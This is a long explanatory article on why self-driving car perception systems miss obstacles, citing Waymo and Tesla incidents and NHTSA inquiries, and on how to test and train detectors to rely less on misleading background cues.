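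HeadTopics reports that Waymo's cars also drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, once after driving past a sign that closed a ramp. The public description fits either a missed sign or a detected sign that the planner did not act on.

### Did the school-bus repair work?

Waymo told NHTSA that it finished installing a software fix for the school-bus problem on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall the following month. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the installation. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

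The fix did not eliminate the problem, but outsiders can't tell how much it helped without knowing the total number of incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 12 incidents in the three months before the fix and 20 in the ten months after it. About 63% would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have halved, from 4 to 2. If the fleet had also doubled its monthly mileage, the rate per mile would have fallen by three quarters. Better reporting could raise the count after the fix, since school districts that know about the problem look for it.

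Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but some violations may have gone uncited, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and then issue a penalty. Schools also close for the summer, which leaves fewer chances for violations.

If the violations happen because the software loses track of the stop arm, rewriting the rule for when the car starts moving will not end them. NHTSA's query covers both what caused the later incidents and whether the fix is adequate.

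### A child who stepped out of a stopped car

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to HeadTopics, she had climbed out of a stopped car in a line of traffic and suffered minor injuries. The Waymo was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone.

A detector can't find a child who is still inside or behind another vehicle. Whether the car can stop in time depends on how far away she is when she comes into view and how fast the car is going. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 12.3 metres to stop from 25 mph, 6.4 metres from 17 mph and 2.8 metres from 10 mph. If she appeared 5 metres ahead, a car with any good detector could have stopped in time from 10 mph, but no car could have from 17 mph, whatever its detector.

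Nothing in the public account suggests that the software was slow to recognise her. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, which concerns a driving decision. Context should also have affected the driving, because a school, a queue of stopped cars and the time of day all make a child more likely to appear, even when the cameras show none.

### How common are these crashes?

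A list of failures doesn't show how often they happen. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reports that, right after the Williston crash, Tesla called Brown's death the first known fatality in 130 million miles on Autopilot and described this as a better record than that of human drivers.

One death is too few to support that claim. If deaths occur at random at a steady rate, one death in 130 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion or so. The US average, roughly one death per 90 million miles, is well inside that range. The comparison also matched supervised driving, mainly on highways and in expensive new cars, with all driving.

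FSD's crash rate in poor visibility is hard to calculate because both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven in those conditions are uncertain. NHTSA believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them uniformly. The agency has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but this would not give the number of miles driven in glare or fog.

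Waymo says, in a claim repeated by HeadTopics, that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is reliable only if the human drivers were on similar roads at similar times and there were enough serious crashes to count. It also doesn't apply to Tesla's FSD, because a human is supposed to catch that system's errors.

Even if the figure is right, it would not show whether the cars do poorly in unusual scenes. If human drivers had 100 serious crashes over some distance and robotaxis had 5, the robotaxis would be far safer overall, but an ordinary driver might have avoided all 5. The figure would also leave out near misses. Waymo's recall filing on school buses reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the violations it covered would not have changed Waymo's crash rate.

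### What it would take to blame a cue

To attribute a missed obstacle to shortcut learning, investigators need evidence about the sensor data, the training set and how changing the surroundings affects detection. The public evidence on the main Tesla cases covers only part of this.

| Evidence | Williston | Delray Beach | FSD in poor visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the approach | None recovered | About 6 seconds of video | Requested by NHTSA |
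| What the software detected | No sign of the truck | Tesla's summary | Logs and annotated video requested |
| What the training data held | Rear views of vehicles | Not described | Counts of fog, glare and dust examples requested for two visibility updates |
| Result with other surroundings | Impossible without images | None described | Not specifically requested |

Engineers would start by running the exact software version from the crash on the recorded sensor data to check that the software misses the object again. If it doesn't, the cause may be timing, an overloaded computer or something else that the recording doesn't capture.

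Next, the engineers would keep the object unchanged and replace its surroundings. Suppose that a car missed a person standing on a motorway, and that the detector finds her in time in 85 of 100 edited versions that put a pavement and houses behind her. The editing may have sharpened her outline, so the engineers also use the same method to make 100 versions with other stretches of motorway behind her. If the detector finds her in only 10 of those, the gap of 75 percentage points is good evidence that the surroundings made the difference. If it finds her in 85 of those as well, the editing is the more likely explanation.

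The engineers would also have to show that detecting her would have prevented the crash, by feeding the corrected detections to the planner and checking whether the car brakes early enough. At Delray Beach, even a severe shortcut in the detector might not have caused the crash, because Tesla had not designed the car to brake for crossing traffic.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla comes closer to this than most public documents. NHTSA asked for video with and without annotations, simulations of what the car's screen would have displayed, and the planned path at the time. It also asked whether Tesla's newer way of processing camera data would have improved detection in each crash. Testing for a spurious cue instead requires changing the scene while keeping the software the same.

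### Why the public rarely sees the evidence

The company that built the system usually controls the data. After the Williston crash, no commercial tool could read the car's records, so the NTSB depended on Tesla to retrieve and interpret them with its own software. To replay a crash, an investigator also needs a working copy of the trained model.

NHTSA can demand such material, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. But a company can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential and file a redacted version for the public, since competitors could use its training data and detection thresholds. The agency may therefore hold evidence about a cue that no outside researcher can check.

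Crash reports often give little detail. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's filing confirms that driver assistance was on but redacts the details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deaths found in the federal records, where details are also redacted.

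Popa's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes in which a Tesla was standing still in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. They might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. They might also have stopped by design, since the 2016 version of Autopilot would halt in its lane if a driver ignored every warning to hold the wheel. A mechanical fault is also possible.

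## How can testers find out which cues a perception system depends on?

Developers can experiment freely on their perception software, which crash investigators rarely get to do. The most informative experiments keep an object the same, change something around it, and check whether the system still reports the object. Methods that take less work give weaker evidence, but they can suggest which change to try first.

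### Splitting the results by place

The easiest method reuses test results the developer already has. Annotators tag each pedestrian in the test set with a context, such as "at a crossing", "on a pavement" or "on a motorway". The developer then calculates the miss rate for each context and reports the highest instead of the average. Zlotnikov and colleagues split their unedited photographs in a similar way, by how often each object and scene occur together.

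Controlled tests can also show differences between detectors that a single average hides. On COCO-O, an existing test set that includes paintings, cartoons and sketches, all the detectors the researchers compared lost about half of their average precision, so they looked equally fragile. When the researchers changed the context in a controlled way, the increase in misses ranged from 24% for one detector to 72% for another.

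The main weakness of splitting results by group is that the groups differ in more than one way. Suppose a detector misses 24% of pedestrians who look small in the image and 4% of those who look large, wherever they are. If 20% of pedestrians in town look small, it misses 8% of people there. If 80% of those on motorways look small, because cameras film them from further away, it misses 20%. A tester comparing the two groups could conclude that the motorway setting causes the extra misses, although they come only from how small the pedestrians look.

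Comparing people of similar size and visibility would expose the mistake. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) recommends separate results for different degrees of occlusion (how much of an object is hidden), because pooling them can bias the assessment. But each extra split leaves fewer people in each group. With only 20 pedestrians in the motorway group, one more miss raises its miss rate by 5 percentage points.

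### What a heat map can show

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a picture to show which regions most influenced a model's output. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes D-RISE, a method that makes these maps for object detectors without access to their inner workings.

D-RISE covers random parts of the picture, about half of it each time, and runs the detector on what is left. It typically does this 5,000 times. For each masked picture, it compares the detection under study with the closest one the detector still produces:

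similarity = overlap of the two boxes × similarity of their class scores × confidence that the box contains an object

D-RISE omits the last term for detectors that don't produce such a confidence. It then adds up the masks, weighted by similarity, so regions that were usually visible when the detector still found the object appear bright.

The tester can also supply a box that the detector should have produced but didn't. For a missed pedestrian on a motorway, a map with bright legs and shoulders would suggest that the detector picked up useful features but failed to detect her at a later stage, while a map with no clear bright region would suggest that it never recognised her. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, the map highlighted the straps of a backpack that the detector had missed.

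Researchers tested whether D-RISE can find a wrong cue by planting one. They trained a detector on pictures with a blue dot at the corner of every box around a fire hydrant. On ordinary pictures, the detector's average precision for hydrants was about 11% lower than before. A dot on an empty patch of background could make it report a hydrant that wasn't there, and D-RISE's map correctly highlighted the dot. When the researchers scrambled a detector's weights, the maps became unintelligible, as they should. Some older saliency methods produce much the same map even after scrambling, so their maps reveal little about the model.

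Even with a sound method, a bright region does not prove that a detector depends on that region. A detector might report a pedestrian if either her legs or the pavement is visible. Random masks hide each half the time. The detector always finds her when the pavement is visible, and finds her half the time when it is hidden. The same is true of her legs, so the two regions come out equally bright. But replacing the pavement in the unmasked picture would change nothing, because her legs are visible. The pavement would matter only if something such as a parked car hid her legs.

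A map also shows where the influential pixels are but not which of their properties matters. If a kerb is highlighted, the detector could be using its colour, its edge or its position in the image. People also aren't very good at judging these maps. When Petsiuk and colleagues showed raters maps from a strong and a weak detector for objects that both found, the raters preferred the strong detector's map 50% of the time and the weak one's 27%.

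### Changing one thing at a time

To find out whether the pavement matters, a tester can take it away. Three changes to a street picture test different kinds of dependence.

| Change | Correct result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pedestrian, replace the crossing with a motorway | Pedestrian reported | The detector needs familiar surroundings |
| Keep the crossing, remove the pedestrian | Nobody reported | The surroundings alone can produce a detection |
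| Put a sofa on an empty motorway | Obstacle reported | The system misses things it doesn't expect there |

The sofa test needs a different pass rule from the pedestrian test. A detector with a fixed list of road users may have no class for furniture, so the sofa test should accept any output that would lead the planner to avoid the sofa, including an unlabelled obstacle detected by lidar.

Background swaps produced the large increases in misses in ContextShift, and the elephant in the living room is an example of an insertion. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested removal on vision-language models, which cut a picture into patches. The researchers deleted the patches that contained an object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object 35% of the time on COCO photographs that contained something that often appears with the object, and 15%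 of the time on photographs that didn't.

Deleting patches probably caused some of these errors, because the models had not trained on pictures with missing patches. The gap may also have the rough shape of the object. But the researchers deleted patches from both groups, so deletion alone does not easily explain the difference of 20 percentage points. The two groups contained different photographs, though, and a stricter test would compare the same photographs with and without the companion.

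A single-change test can only show whether a system depends on a cue that someone thought to change. For example, a team that only replaces pavements with motorways will not discover that its detector relies on the shadows under people's feet.

### Tests that need no labels

Labelling every pedestrian in a million frames is expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing the system's outputs before and after a change to the input, so the tester doesn't need the correct answer for either. The tester states in advance how the change should affect the output. If the tester mirrors a street picture, the boxes around pedestrians should be mirrored too. If the tester darkens it slightly, the system should still detect the same pedestrians.

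Some of these relations apply in only one direction. Enlarging a pedestrian, for example, shouldn't make her harder to find. Zlotnikov and colleagues' detectors passed a version of this test on average, with 5% to 12% fewer misses after the researchers enlarged an object. Hosseini and colleagues used an even simpler relation, that an entirely black picture contains no objects. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in question in 6.6% of its answers on one set of classes, and Llama-3.2 in 4.9%, while a third model, LLaVA, never did.

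A tester could run this kind of check on unlabelled footage from a whole fleet of cars. Software would add a billboard beside the road in each recording and flag every case in which the system no longer detected a pedestrian it had detected before. Engineers would then need to review only the flagged cases.

A test that compares a detector's answers before and after a change to the scene can miss consistent errors. A detector that misses a person both times passes, and one that never reported anything would pass most such tests. The test's assumption about how the two answers should relate can also be false. Heavy fog hides people, so a different answer in fog may be correct. Mirroring a street scene moves the traffic to the other side of the road, which also changes the context.

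### Letting software look for the cue

Generative models can propose changes that a human tester might overlook. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that writes a caption for a test picture, changes one element of the caption and uses an image generator to edit the picture to match. The changed element may be the main subject, another object, the background, a descriptive word or the style of the image. The edits are meant to leave the correct label unchanged, so any drop in accuracy should come from the edit.

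They tested image classifiers on 15 kinds of object that often appear with misleading cues. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 79.9% to 74.0%. Across the models, background changes had the largest effect on confidence. In one example, the network no longer recognised a dog sled when the edit replaced the huskies pulling it with schnauzers. A driving version of the test might replace a pedestrian's rucksack with a surfboard, or the shops behind her with a concrete barrier.

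SpurLens searches existing photographs instead of editing them. A language model suggests up to 32 things that often appear near an object, and an open-vocabulary detector scores every photograph for each of them. For every suggestion, SpurLens compares the tested model's accuracy on the 50 or 100 highest-scoring photographs with its accuracy on the same number of lowest-scoring ones. It keeps the cue with the largest gap in accuracy.

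Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of unusual settings such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it was seven times as likely to report one in a street scene as in a random picture. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy was 88.0% with the strongest cue present and 67.6% without it. These are general-purpose models answering yes-or-no questions, so their results are weak evidence about a car's detector, but the search would work on road footage.

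Choosing the largest of many gaps makes the result look stronger than it is. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time whatever the cue, and the test uses 100 photographs at each end. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 percentage points in one direction or the other. If a tester tries 30 unrelated cues, the largest gap will average nearly 9 points even though none of the cues matters. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance did not explain them. Testers can also choose the cue using half of the photographs and measure its gap on the other half.

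Like any test that splits images by context, SpurLens also can't isolate the effect of one cue, because warehouses differ from streets in lighting, clutter and camera angle. It works best for producing a shortlist of cues, which testers can then add or remove one at a time.

### Do edited pictures test the detector or the editing?

An edited picture can make a detector fail for reasons unrelated to the cue, as with the pasted objects in ContextShift. An image generator may also leave a faint texture that no camera produces. A detector that fails on such a picture might still work well on a real motorway. Another detector could use these artefacts to find the person in the picture, and the test would then overstate its ability.

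Testers can check whether the editing software itself affects the results by running pictures through it without changing their content. When Prabhu and colleagues did this, ResNet-50 scored 79.9% on the reconstructed pictures, the same as on the originals. The other three models' scores changed by 0.4 percentage points or less. The image generator therefore had little or no effect on the scores when it only reproduced a picture.

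The image-editing model may do more damage when it has to generate new content. Prabhu and colleagues measured how far each set of pictures differed statistically from the originals, with zero meaning no difference. The reconstructions scored 13.6 and the edited pictures 55.4. Some of that increase comes from the intended change of content, but comparing the edited pictures with the reconstructions doesn't show how much of the rest is damage.

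An edit can also destroy the object it was supposed to leave unchanged. Human raters judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 edited pictures. If the other 5% no longer showed the object, they could account for up to 4 of the 5.9 points that ResNet-50 lost. The 5% figure is uncertain because the sample was small, but testers should have people check the edited pictures before attributing the errors to the model. Background edits need particular care because the generator sometimes changed the wrong part of the picture.

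As a second control, testers can edit both sides of the comparison equally, as in the proposed crash analysis. This removes the general effect of pasting, but a pasted pedestrian may still blend better into a street than a motorway. Testers can also check unedited photographs. If the detector also does worse on real people in similar places, matched for size and visibility, editing artefacts are a much less likely explanation.

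### Simulators and test tracks

In a simulator, testers can change one thing for a whole encounter and keep the rest of the scene the same. For example, a woman can step out at the same moment and in the same light as the car drives towards her, once with a pavement behind her and once without. The test then measures both whether the detector finds her and whether the car stops.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a system that generates simulated scenes to expose perception errors in Baidu's Apollo software. Of 1,200 runs, 11 ended badly, eight of them in collisions. In one, Apollo never detected a deer at an intersection and hit it. In another, it detected a pedestrian only at close range and braked too late.

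These collisions don't show which cue was missing, if any. Apollo may never have been trained on deer, or the simulated deer may have looked too little like a real one. Placing the same deer on a grass verge and in a car park would help testers tell whether the intersection mattered.

The main weakness of simulation is its limited realism. A simulator has to reproduce how light, rain and laser pulses reach the sensors, which takes a lot of computing and is still imperfect. Piazzoni and colleagues cite research in which perception models transferred poorly between real and synthetic data. A detector could therefore rely on one cue in the simulator and another on the road. Engineers can check for this by recreating some real drives toward a pedestrian in the simulator and comparing the distances at which the detector first detects the pedestrian.

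A test track uses real light, real sensors and a physical target, such as the dummy vehicles NHTSA used after the Williston crash. Testers can also run a single-change test there by driving towards the same dummy at the same speed, first on bare asphalt and then with a portable kerb and a painted crossing in place. If the car brakes late only on the bare asphalt, image-editing artefacts are an unlikely cause.

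Track tests, however, involve few runs and use dummies, which differ from real people. Tracks are also unusual settings, usually wide, empty and without buildings. A detector that depends on busy streets might do worse there than in town. One trained on a lot of track footage might do better there than it would on real roads.

### Feeding measured errors into a simulation

A perception error model avoids the problem of simulating sensors. As Piazzoni and colleagues did in their earlier jaywalking test, testers add errors to the simulator's perfect list of objects before it reaches the planner:

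perceived world = true world + perception errors

In PEM, Piazzoni and colleagues estimated the errors by running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and sorted objects by how much of each was visible. For each combination of sector, ring and visibility, they estimated how likely a detected object was to stay detected at the next moment, how likely a missed object was to stay missed, and how far off the software's position estimates tended to be.

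They then simulated a jaywalking pedestrian 500 times with each of three sensor sets. When the simulation used the errors of a single front camera, the car came within a metre of her in 99.2% of runs. With lidar, alone or combined with camera and radar, it never came that close. The camera version misjudged her position so badly that the planner did not predict a collision. It had detected her about as often as the others, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem.

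Testers can miss such dangers if they simulate perfect perception. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) gives examples of simulated scenes in which a planner avoided every collision when it received perfect information. When the simulation included realistic errors that varied with the scene, the planner's paths led to collisions.

The result depends on what the error model assumes. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) represents errors as random jumps, measurement noise and a limited bias. These assumptions simplify the mathematics of controlling a car and may describe a noisy sensor well. But the errors of a detector that relies on a wrong cue are less random, because it tends to miss the same kind of person in the same kind of place.

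Suppose that 99% of encounters with pedestrians happen in ordinary places, where the detector misses the person in 5% of frames, at random. The other 1% happen in unusual places, where it never detects the person. Overall, the detector misses the person in about 6% of frames, and it misses one person in 100 for the whole encounter. Under an error model that treats every frame as independent, 20 misses in a row would be practically impossible, as in the earlier example of a 10% miss rate.

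Allowing for runs of misses, as PEM does, isn't enough if the model pools all the places together. In the pooled data, a miss follows another miss about 21% of the time, which puts the chance of 20 misses in a row at

0.06 × 0.21¹⁹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴,

or one encounter in 100 trillion. The simulated car would practically never hit anyone, while the real one would fail to detect one pedestrian in every hundred.

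PEM's categories cover direction, distance and visibility but not background, so it would give a person on a motorway the same chance of detection as an equally visible person at the same distance on a pavement. Developers could estimate the errors separately for each kind of place, or replay the complete sequence of errors from recorded encounters. PEM also never adds objects that aren't there, so it can't show how often a car would brake for them.

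### A test plan for a pedestrian detector

The following plan is for a car that travels at up to 100 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 63 metres to stop from that speed. The team requires the perception system to be tracking the pedestrian by the time she is 75 metres away, which leaves a margin of 12 metres, or about 0.4 seconds.

| What varies | Settings |
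|---|---|
| Place | Pavement edge, crossing, carriageway away from a crossing, motorway beside a stopped car |
| Lighting | Day, dusk, night with headlights |
| Clothing | Dark, pale, high-visibility |
| Carried or pushed object | None, umbrella, suitcase, bicycle |

This gives 144 combinations. The team runs all of them in a simulator because some effects appear only in particular combinations, such as dark clothing on a motorway at night. Changing one setting at a time from a single baseline would require only 11 combinations, but it would miss those effects. The team also repeats a dozen of the 144 on a track.

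Testers write down the expected results before running the detector, so that nobody can excuse a failure afterwards. A change of place should not affect detection. Darkness may delay detection, but not beyond the 75-metre limit. For a person pushing a bicycle, either "pedestrian" or "cyclist" is acceptable, as long as the system keeps one continuous track with the right direction, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe.

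Testers should also design every encounter so that the car would hit the pedestrian if it did not react. A test full of harmless encounters would make any detector look safe because, as *MTBF Model for AVs* points out, a missed object causes a collision only in a dangerous traffic situation. For example, missing a vehicle ahead that is pulling away may do no harm.

An encounter counts as failed if the system isn't tracking the pedestrian at 75 metres, or if it later loses her for more than 0.4 seconds. The 0.4-second limit matches the gap that led to collisions in the simulated motorway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, but each car would need its own limit.

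To pass, the system may fail at most 10 of 1,000 encounters in each place. It must also drive through 1,000 empty versions of each scene and report a lasting false pedestrian in no more than 10. Without the second rule, a detector that reported people everywhere would pass. These limits are illustrative, and real ones would have to be much stricter and would take far more encounters to check.

Suppose the same 1,000 simulated pedestrians appear in each place, with these results:

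| Place | Frames missed | Encounters failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement edge | 6% | 2 of 1,000 |
| Crossing | 5% | 1 of 1,000 |
| Carriageway away from a crossing | 6% | 7 of 1,000 |
| Motorway beside a stopped car | 7% | 28 of 1,000 |
| All places | 6% | 38 of 4,000 |

The frame-by-frame results barely differ between places, and the overall failure rate of 0.95% would meet a 1% limit. The system still fails the test because it failed 28 encounters on the motorway. Misses elsewhere were mostly brief, but on the motorway the detector missed some people for the whole approach.

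The team should also connect the planner and record how close the car comes to each pedestrian, since a collision count leaves out near misses. In the lidar failure study, when a vehicle briefly vanished from the car's perception, the car had fewer collisions in stop-and-go traffic than on the motorway. But it came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of those stop-and-go runs, compared with 2.3% when perception worked normally.

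To find the cue, the engineers would take the 28 failed motorway encounters and change one part of the scene at a time. They might remove the stopped car, replace the crash barrier with a hedge, or add a strip of pavement under the pedestrian's feet. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 20 of the 28 encounters when only pavement is added, but in only 2 when a strip of differently coloured asphalt is added instead, it very probably depends on pavement, at least in the simulator. Testing the real car on a track with a dummy and a portable strip of paving would show whether it does too.

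## Can training make a detector depend less on surroundings?

Training can make a detector depend somewhat less on an object's surroundings. Several changes to training make models more accurate on objects in unusual places, but none removes the problem. Most of the good results come from classifiers, not detectors.

### Adding pictures that break the pattern

If nearly all the pedestrians in the training data stand on pavements, developers can add pictures of pedestrians elsewhere. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried this kind of remedy on YOLO26M, one of the detectors they had tested with swapped backgrounds. They retrained versions of it on COCO's 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 altered copies, using one kind of alteration for each version, such as a new background or a rotated object. They compared these versions with one retrained on the photographs alone.

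On 990 unaltered test photographs, the five main alterations reduced misses by 8.9% to 21.1% and raised average precision by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. These two improvements are probably the same result expressed in two ways, because average precision and misses per picture add up to exactly 1 for every version.

Retraining may increase false detections, which could make a car brake needlessly. The retrained versions produced 22% to 36% more boxes, and Zlotnikov and colleagues don't report how many were false. Objects the detector had previously missed can account for only a few of the extra boxes. After training with swapped backgrounds, the detector missed 0.022 fewer objects per picture but produced 36% more boxes, which is at least 0.36 extra boxes per picture if it had averaged at least one. Some of the extra boxes may mark real objects that annotators overlooked.

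Training on swapped backgrounds also improved detection only slightly in pictures with swapped backgrounds. Average precision on those pictures, as a fraction of the score on unaltered ones, rose from 0.346 to 0.385. Training on rotated objects raised this fraction for rotated objects from 0.594 to 0.823. Rotation was probably easier to learn because the training covered just four angles, whereas the test backgrounds came from scenes not used in training.

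The researchers report that background swaps also gave the best protection against the other alterations, but the gain is less than 1 point when both averages cover the same four alterations. They reported a gain of 11.3 points because they compared an average over those four with a baseline average over five, and the fifth was by far the hardest.

Swapping backgrounds is a form of copy-and-paste augmentation, in which software cuts labelled objects out of training pictures and pastes them into others. The objects keep their labels, so the new pictures need little labelling by hand. However, if every person on a motorway in the training data is a cut-out, the detector may learn to rely on the edges left by pasting, which real people don't have.

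Developers also have to decide where to paste objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues cite work by Dvornik and colleagues in which mismatched backgrounds made performance worse. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) points out that the best mix of backgrounds is unclear. Pasting pedestrians equally often into every kind of scene would teach the detector that they are equally likely to appear in all of them, when they are actually more common in some than in others.

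### Collecting rare scenes from a fleet

Real pictures of people on motorways have no pasted edges, but they are scarce. A company with many cars on the road can program them to save footage when the detector may have missed an obstacle, such as when a driver brakes hard but the detector finds nothing ahead.

Suppose a car meets a person on a motorway once every 100,000 km. Fifty test cars each driving 200 km a day would meet one such person every ten days, while a million customers' cars each driving 40 km a day would meet 400 every day.

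The rule for saving footage determines which failures the company learns about. If the cars save footage only when the detector reports a person in an odd place, they will never save footage of the people it misses. If they save footage when the driver brakes, they will record people the driver noticed, but not someone on the hard shoulder whom drivers pass without braking.

The new pictures also need enough influence on training. If developers add 400 to a million ordinary pictures, the new ones make up only about 0.04% of the examples in the average loss. Developers can repeat the rare pictures or give them more weight, but *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of remedies by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), cites research showing that accuracy on the worst group can fall again as training continues. The survey also reports that, with very large networks, discarding some of the common pictures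 worked better than giving the rare ones extra weight, although it wastes data.

### Training for the worst group

Another remedy keeps the pictures and changes the number that training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues sorted their Waterbirds pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Instead of the average loss over all pictures, they minimised

largest group loss = max(average loss in group 1, …, average loss in group 4).

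Suppose that 95% of the pedestrians in the training data are in usual places, with an average loss of 0.10, and 5% are in unusual places, with an average loss of 0.80. Suppose also that an adjustment to the network would change these losses to 0.14 and 0.30. Ordinary training would not make this adjustment, because the overall average loss would rise from 0.135 to 0.148. Worst-group training would make it, because the largest group loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.30.

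The new formula was not enough by itself. A network that memorises its training pictures has close to zero loss in every group, so there is almost nothing left to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation by penalising large weights or by stopping training early.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
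| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty on weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 24.6 points compared with ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points. But it didn't make up for the shortage of examples in the smallest group, which had only 56 training pictures. The network was 15.4 points less accurate on new pictures from that group than on the training ones, compared with a difference of 1.0 point for the largest group.

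A driving company would have to label every training example with its group, although the car would not need those labels on the road. The group on which the detector does worst might also be hard for a reason unrelated to surroundings, such as rain at night or wrong labels. Training would then concentrate on that group without reducing the detector's reliance on pavements.

### Retraining only the last layer

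An ordinary network may recognise both the bird and the background but give the background too much weight. The network's last layer sets those weights when it turns features into class scores. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) describes a method that retrains only that layer, using a small set of pictures in which the misleading pattern does not hold. For large image classifiers, this took minutes on one graphics processor.

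Someone still has to find the exceptions, because the small set has to be balanced across the groups (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). The useful features also have to reach the last layer, and networks sometimes discard them earlier. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky note this problem in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024), and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on features from all the layers.

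These methods may help detectors less than they help classifiers. In the ContextShift tests, detectors often produced no candidate box for an object in an unlikely scene. New weights in the last layer can't recover an object that the detector lost before the final scoring.

### Judging the object apart from its background

Instead of reweighting features, Janouskova and colleagues run the classifier twice, on the whole picture and on a crop around the object. A separate model, OWLv2, first proposes boxes and gives each an "objectness" score for how much it looks like an object of any kind. The classifier names the contents of each crop, and the software keeps the crop with the highest value of

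objectness × classifier confidence.

It then compares this value with the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole picture, multiplied by the highest objectness score, and uses the label with the larger value. In one example, the classifier labelled a crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole picture "car" with 80%, and the combined method chose "car". In another, the classifier labelled the whole picture "tennis ball" and the crop "apple", and the combined method correctly chose "apple".

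The results for SigLIP2, a large model that matches pictures to text, show that simply removing context has a drawback. Hard ImageNet is a set of photographs in which objects and backgrounds are strongly linked.

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Crop only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, everyday photographs | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
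| Animals on rare backgrounds | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |

Cropping lost about 5 points on everyday photographs and 17 on Hard ImageNet, though OWLv2 caused some of the Hard ImageNet loss by choosing the wrong region. The combined method recovered nearly all of the loss and also did better on rare backgrounds. A detector that ignored context would probably suffer a similar loss on distant or half-hidden pedestrians.

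Restoring context can also bring back reliance on the wrong cue. On artificial pictures of dogs, with backgrounds that changed between training and testing, a smaller network scored 37.9% on whole pictures. A version trained on crops scored 94.3% on crops, but the combined method scored 83.0% because a confident wrong answer based on the background sometimes overrode a correct one based on the dog.

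In a car, this method would depend on finding the pedestrian first. If the model that proposes boxes misses a person on a motorway, there is no crop to classify. Janouskova and colleagues identify proposing boxes as the main limitation of their method.

### Removing context from a planner

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce an end-to-end planner's reliance on wrong cues. In their example, other cars in the recordings brake mostly at junctions, so a planner could learn to slow down at every junction and respond slowly when a car brakes elsewhere.

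Their method builds on the backdoor adjustment, a formula for separating the effect of something in the scene from the effect of the context it usually appears in:

P(action if we put X in the scene) = sum over contexts of P(action given X and the context) × P(context)

Suppose half of all driving is in town and half on motorways. Drivers slow down in 50% of town scenes and 10% of motorway scenes, whether or not there is a billboard. One scene in five has a billboard, and 90% of those scenes are in town. In the recordings, drivers then slow down in 46% of scenes with a billboard and 26% of scenes without one, so billboards look like a reason to slow down. The formula gives town and motorway equal weight in both cases, so both figures become 30% and the apparent effect of billboards disappears.

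A planner's training data doesn't include a list of contexts, so Tang and colleagues made one by running a trained planner over its training data and sorting the planner's internal descriptions of objects, map features and other road users into 19 clusters. They then trained a new planner from scratch, with added modules that estimate the part of each description that the context alone predicts and subtract it.

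On nuScenes recordings, the modified VAD-tiny planner had a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.44% for the original. Its path error fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres, and it ran only slightly slower. In a closed-loop simulator, its success rate rose from 14.2% to 19.4%, so it still failed about four times in five.

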